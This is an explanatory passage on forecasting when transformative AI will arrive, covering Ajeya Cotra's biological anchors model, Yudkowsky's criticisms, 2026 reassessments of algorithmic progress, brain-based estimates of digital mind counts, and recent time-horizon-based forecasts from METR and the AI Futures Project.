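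To estimate when transformative AI would arrive, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's economic output. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

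### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

Yudkowsky argued that Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra were all wrong to base AI forecasts on the brain's computation, because AI would use computation so differently that the brain's total was irrelevant. He compared their approach to forecasting human-level AI for the year in which a computer could first draw about 20 watts, the power a brain uses.

Yudkowsky's analogy between computation and power supply goes too far. Cotra relied on measurements of how networks improve with more training computation, while researchers had found no such link between a computer's power supply and its abilities. Yudkowsky's point does apply to the step from the brain's FLOP/s to the size of the model, for which Cotra had no comparable evidence.

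He also argued that the estimate was too high because the brain can run only about a hundred operations in sequence each second. A fast processor can do the work of many slow ones by taking their operations in turn, but many slow processors can't always do the work of a fast one. A designer who can run a billion operations in sequence each second should therefore need fewer in total than the brain does. The ArcFace network fits this pattern, with more serial steps than the brain's first response to a face but far fewer operations, although it also does a narrower task.

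Yudkowsky expected better methods to arrive well before 2050, because researchers look for ways to use less computation instead of waiting until they have enough for a demanding method. He thought Cotra's allowance for better algorithms was too small, because it seemed to imply that researchers with 2006 methods could match any achievement of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computation. He also noted that 2050 was 30 years away, which is how far off forecasters always put strong AI, according to a joke known as Platt's law.

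Defenders replied that the estimate was still useful as a loose upper limit. If someone could afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force in 2050, someone would probably have built transformative AI by then, by that method or a cheaper one. Yudkowsky doubted that brute force would work at all, and expected networks like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, not to improve much beyond its level. A forecast that puts AI 30 years away, as Platt's law describes, can still have good reasons behind it.

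Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) judged Cotra's date about 20 years too late but found most of her assumptions sound. Larger training runs had continued to produce better models, and no new approach had replaced them. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the date was too late, but mainly because of progress within the existing approach.

The largest error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra's model and a later version of it assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency grew by about 200% a year, roughly tripling. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of how much computation networks needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy at classifying images. Progress on that easy task was much slower than progress at the frontier of AI. She had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

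The computation available for training, adjusted for efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, partly because of growth in computing power. With this faster growth, the later version of the model gives a date of about 2030. Keeping only one of Cotra's anchors, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the date, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel each other out.

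Growth this fast also makes the brain estimate less important. A brain estimate ten times higher would raise both the computation per second and the number of parameters tenfold. If the training data grew in proportion to the parameters, training would take 100 times as much computation. This would delay the forecast date by 3.6 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, and by less than two years at 10.7-fold growth.

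### Brain estimates in 2026

Some researchers now use the figures to estimate how many digital minds there could be, instead of predicting dates. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates how many AI systems might have traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence, which would make them candidates for moral concern. He expects there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. One of his two methods divides the computing power available for such systems by the amount each one needs, which he sets at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

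Sharma uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain in a similar calculation, as a unit of comparison rather than a claim about minds. He estimates that the computers running machine learning in 2024 could perform 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s. That is equivalent to 180,000 to 1.1 million brains by his figure, or 1.8 million to 11 million by Shiller's. He also calculates that if the world used all its energy for computing, at 10¹² FLOP per joule, it could run the equivalent of two billion brains.

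A tenfold error matters more here than in a forecast of dates, because it changes the estimated number of systems tenfold rather than moving a date by a few years. It affects Shiller's overall conclusions less, since he expects demand for such systems to limit their number more than the supply of computing power does.

Forecasts of when AI will match people now rely mostly on measurements of AI itself. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes how Cotra, now at the AI evaluation group METR, judges progress by time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. Early in 2026 she found that her January predictions already looked much too conservative.

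The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still compares the computation available with the amount required. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set the requirement using time horizons, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers, rather than estimates of the brain's computation. They preferred to extend the trend in that speed-up until AI could replace a company's programmers.

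In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied most on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, so the forecasters calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. They concluded that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

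Direct measurements have not made such forecasts stable. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. METR's own estimate was also rough, and the organization would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.
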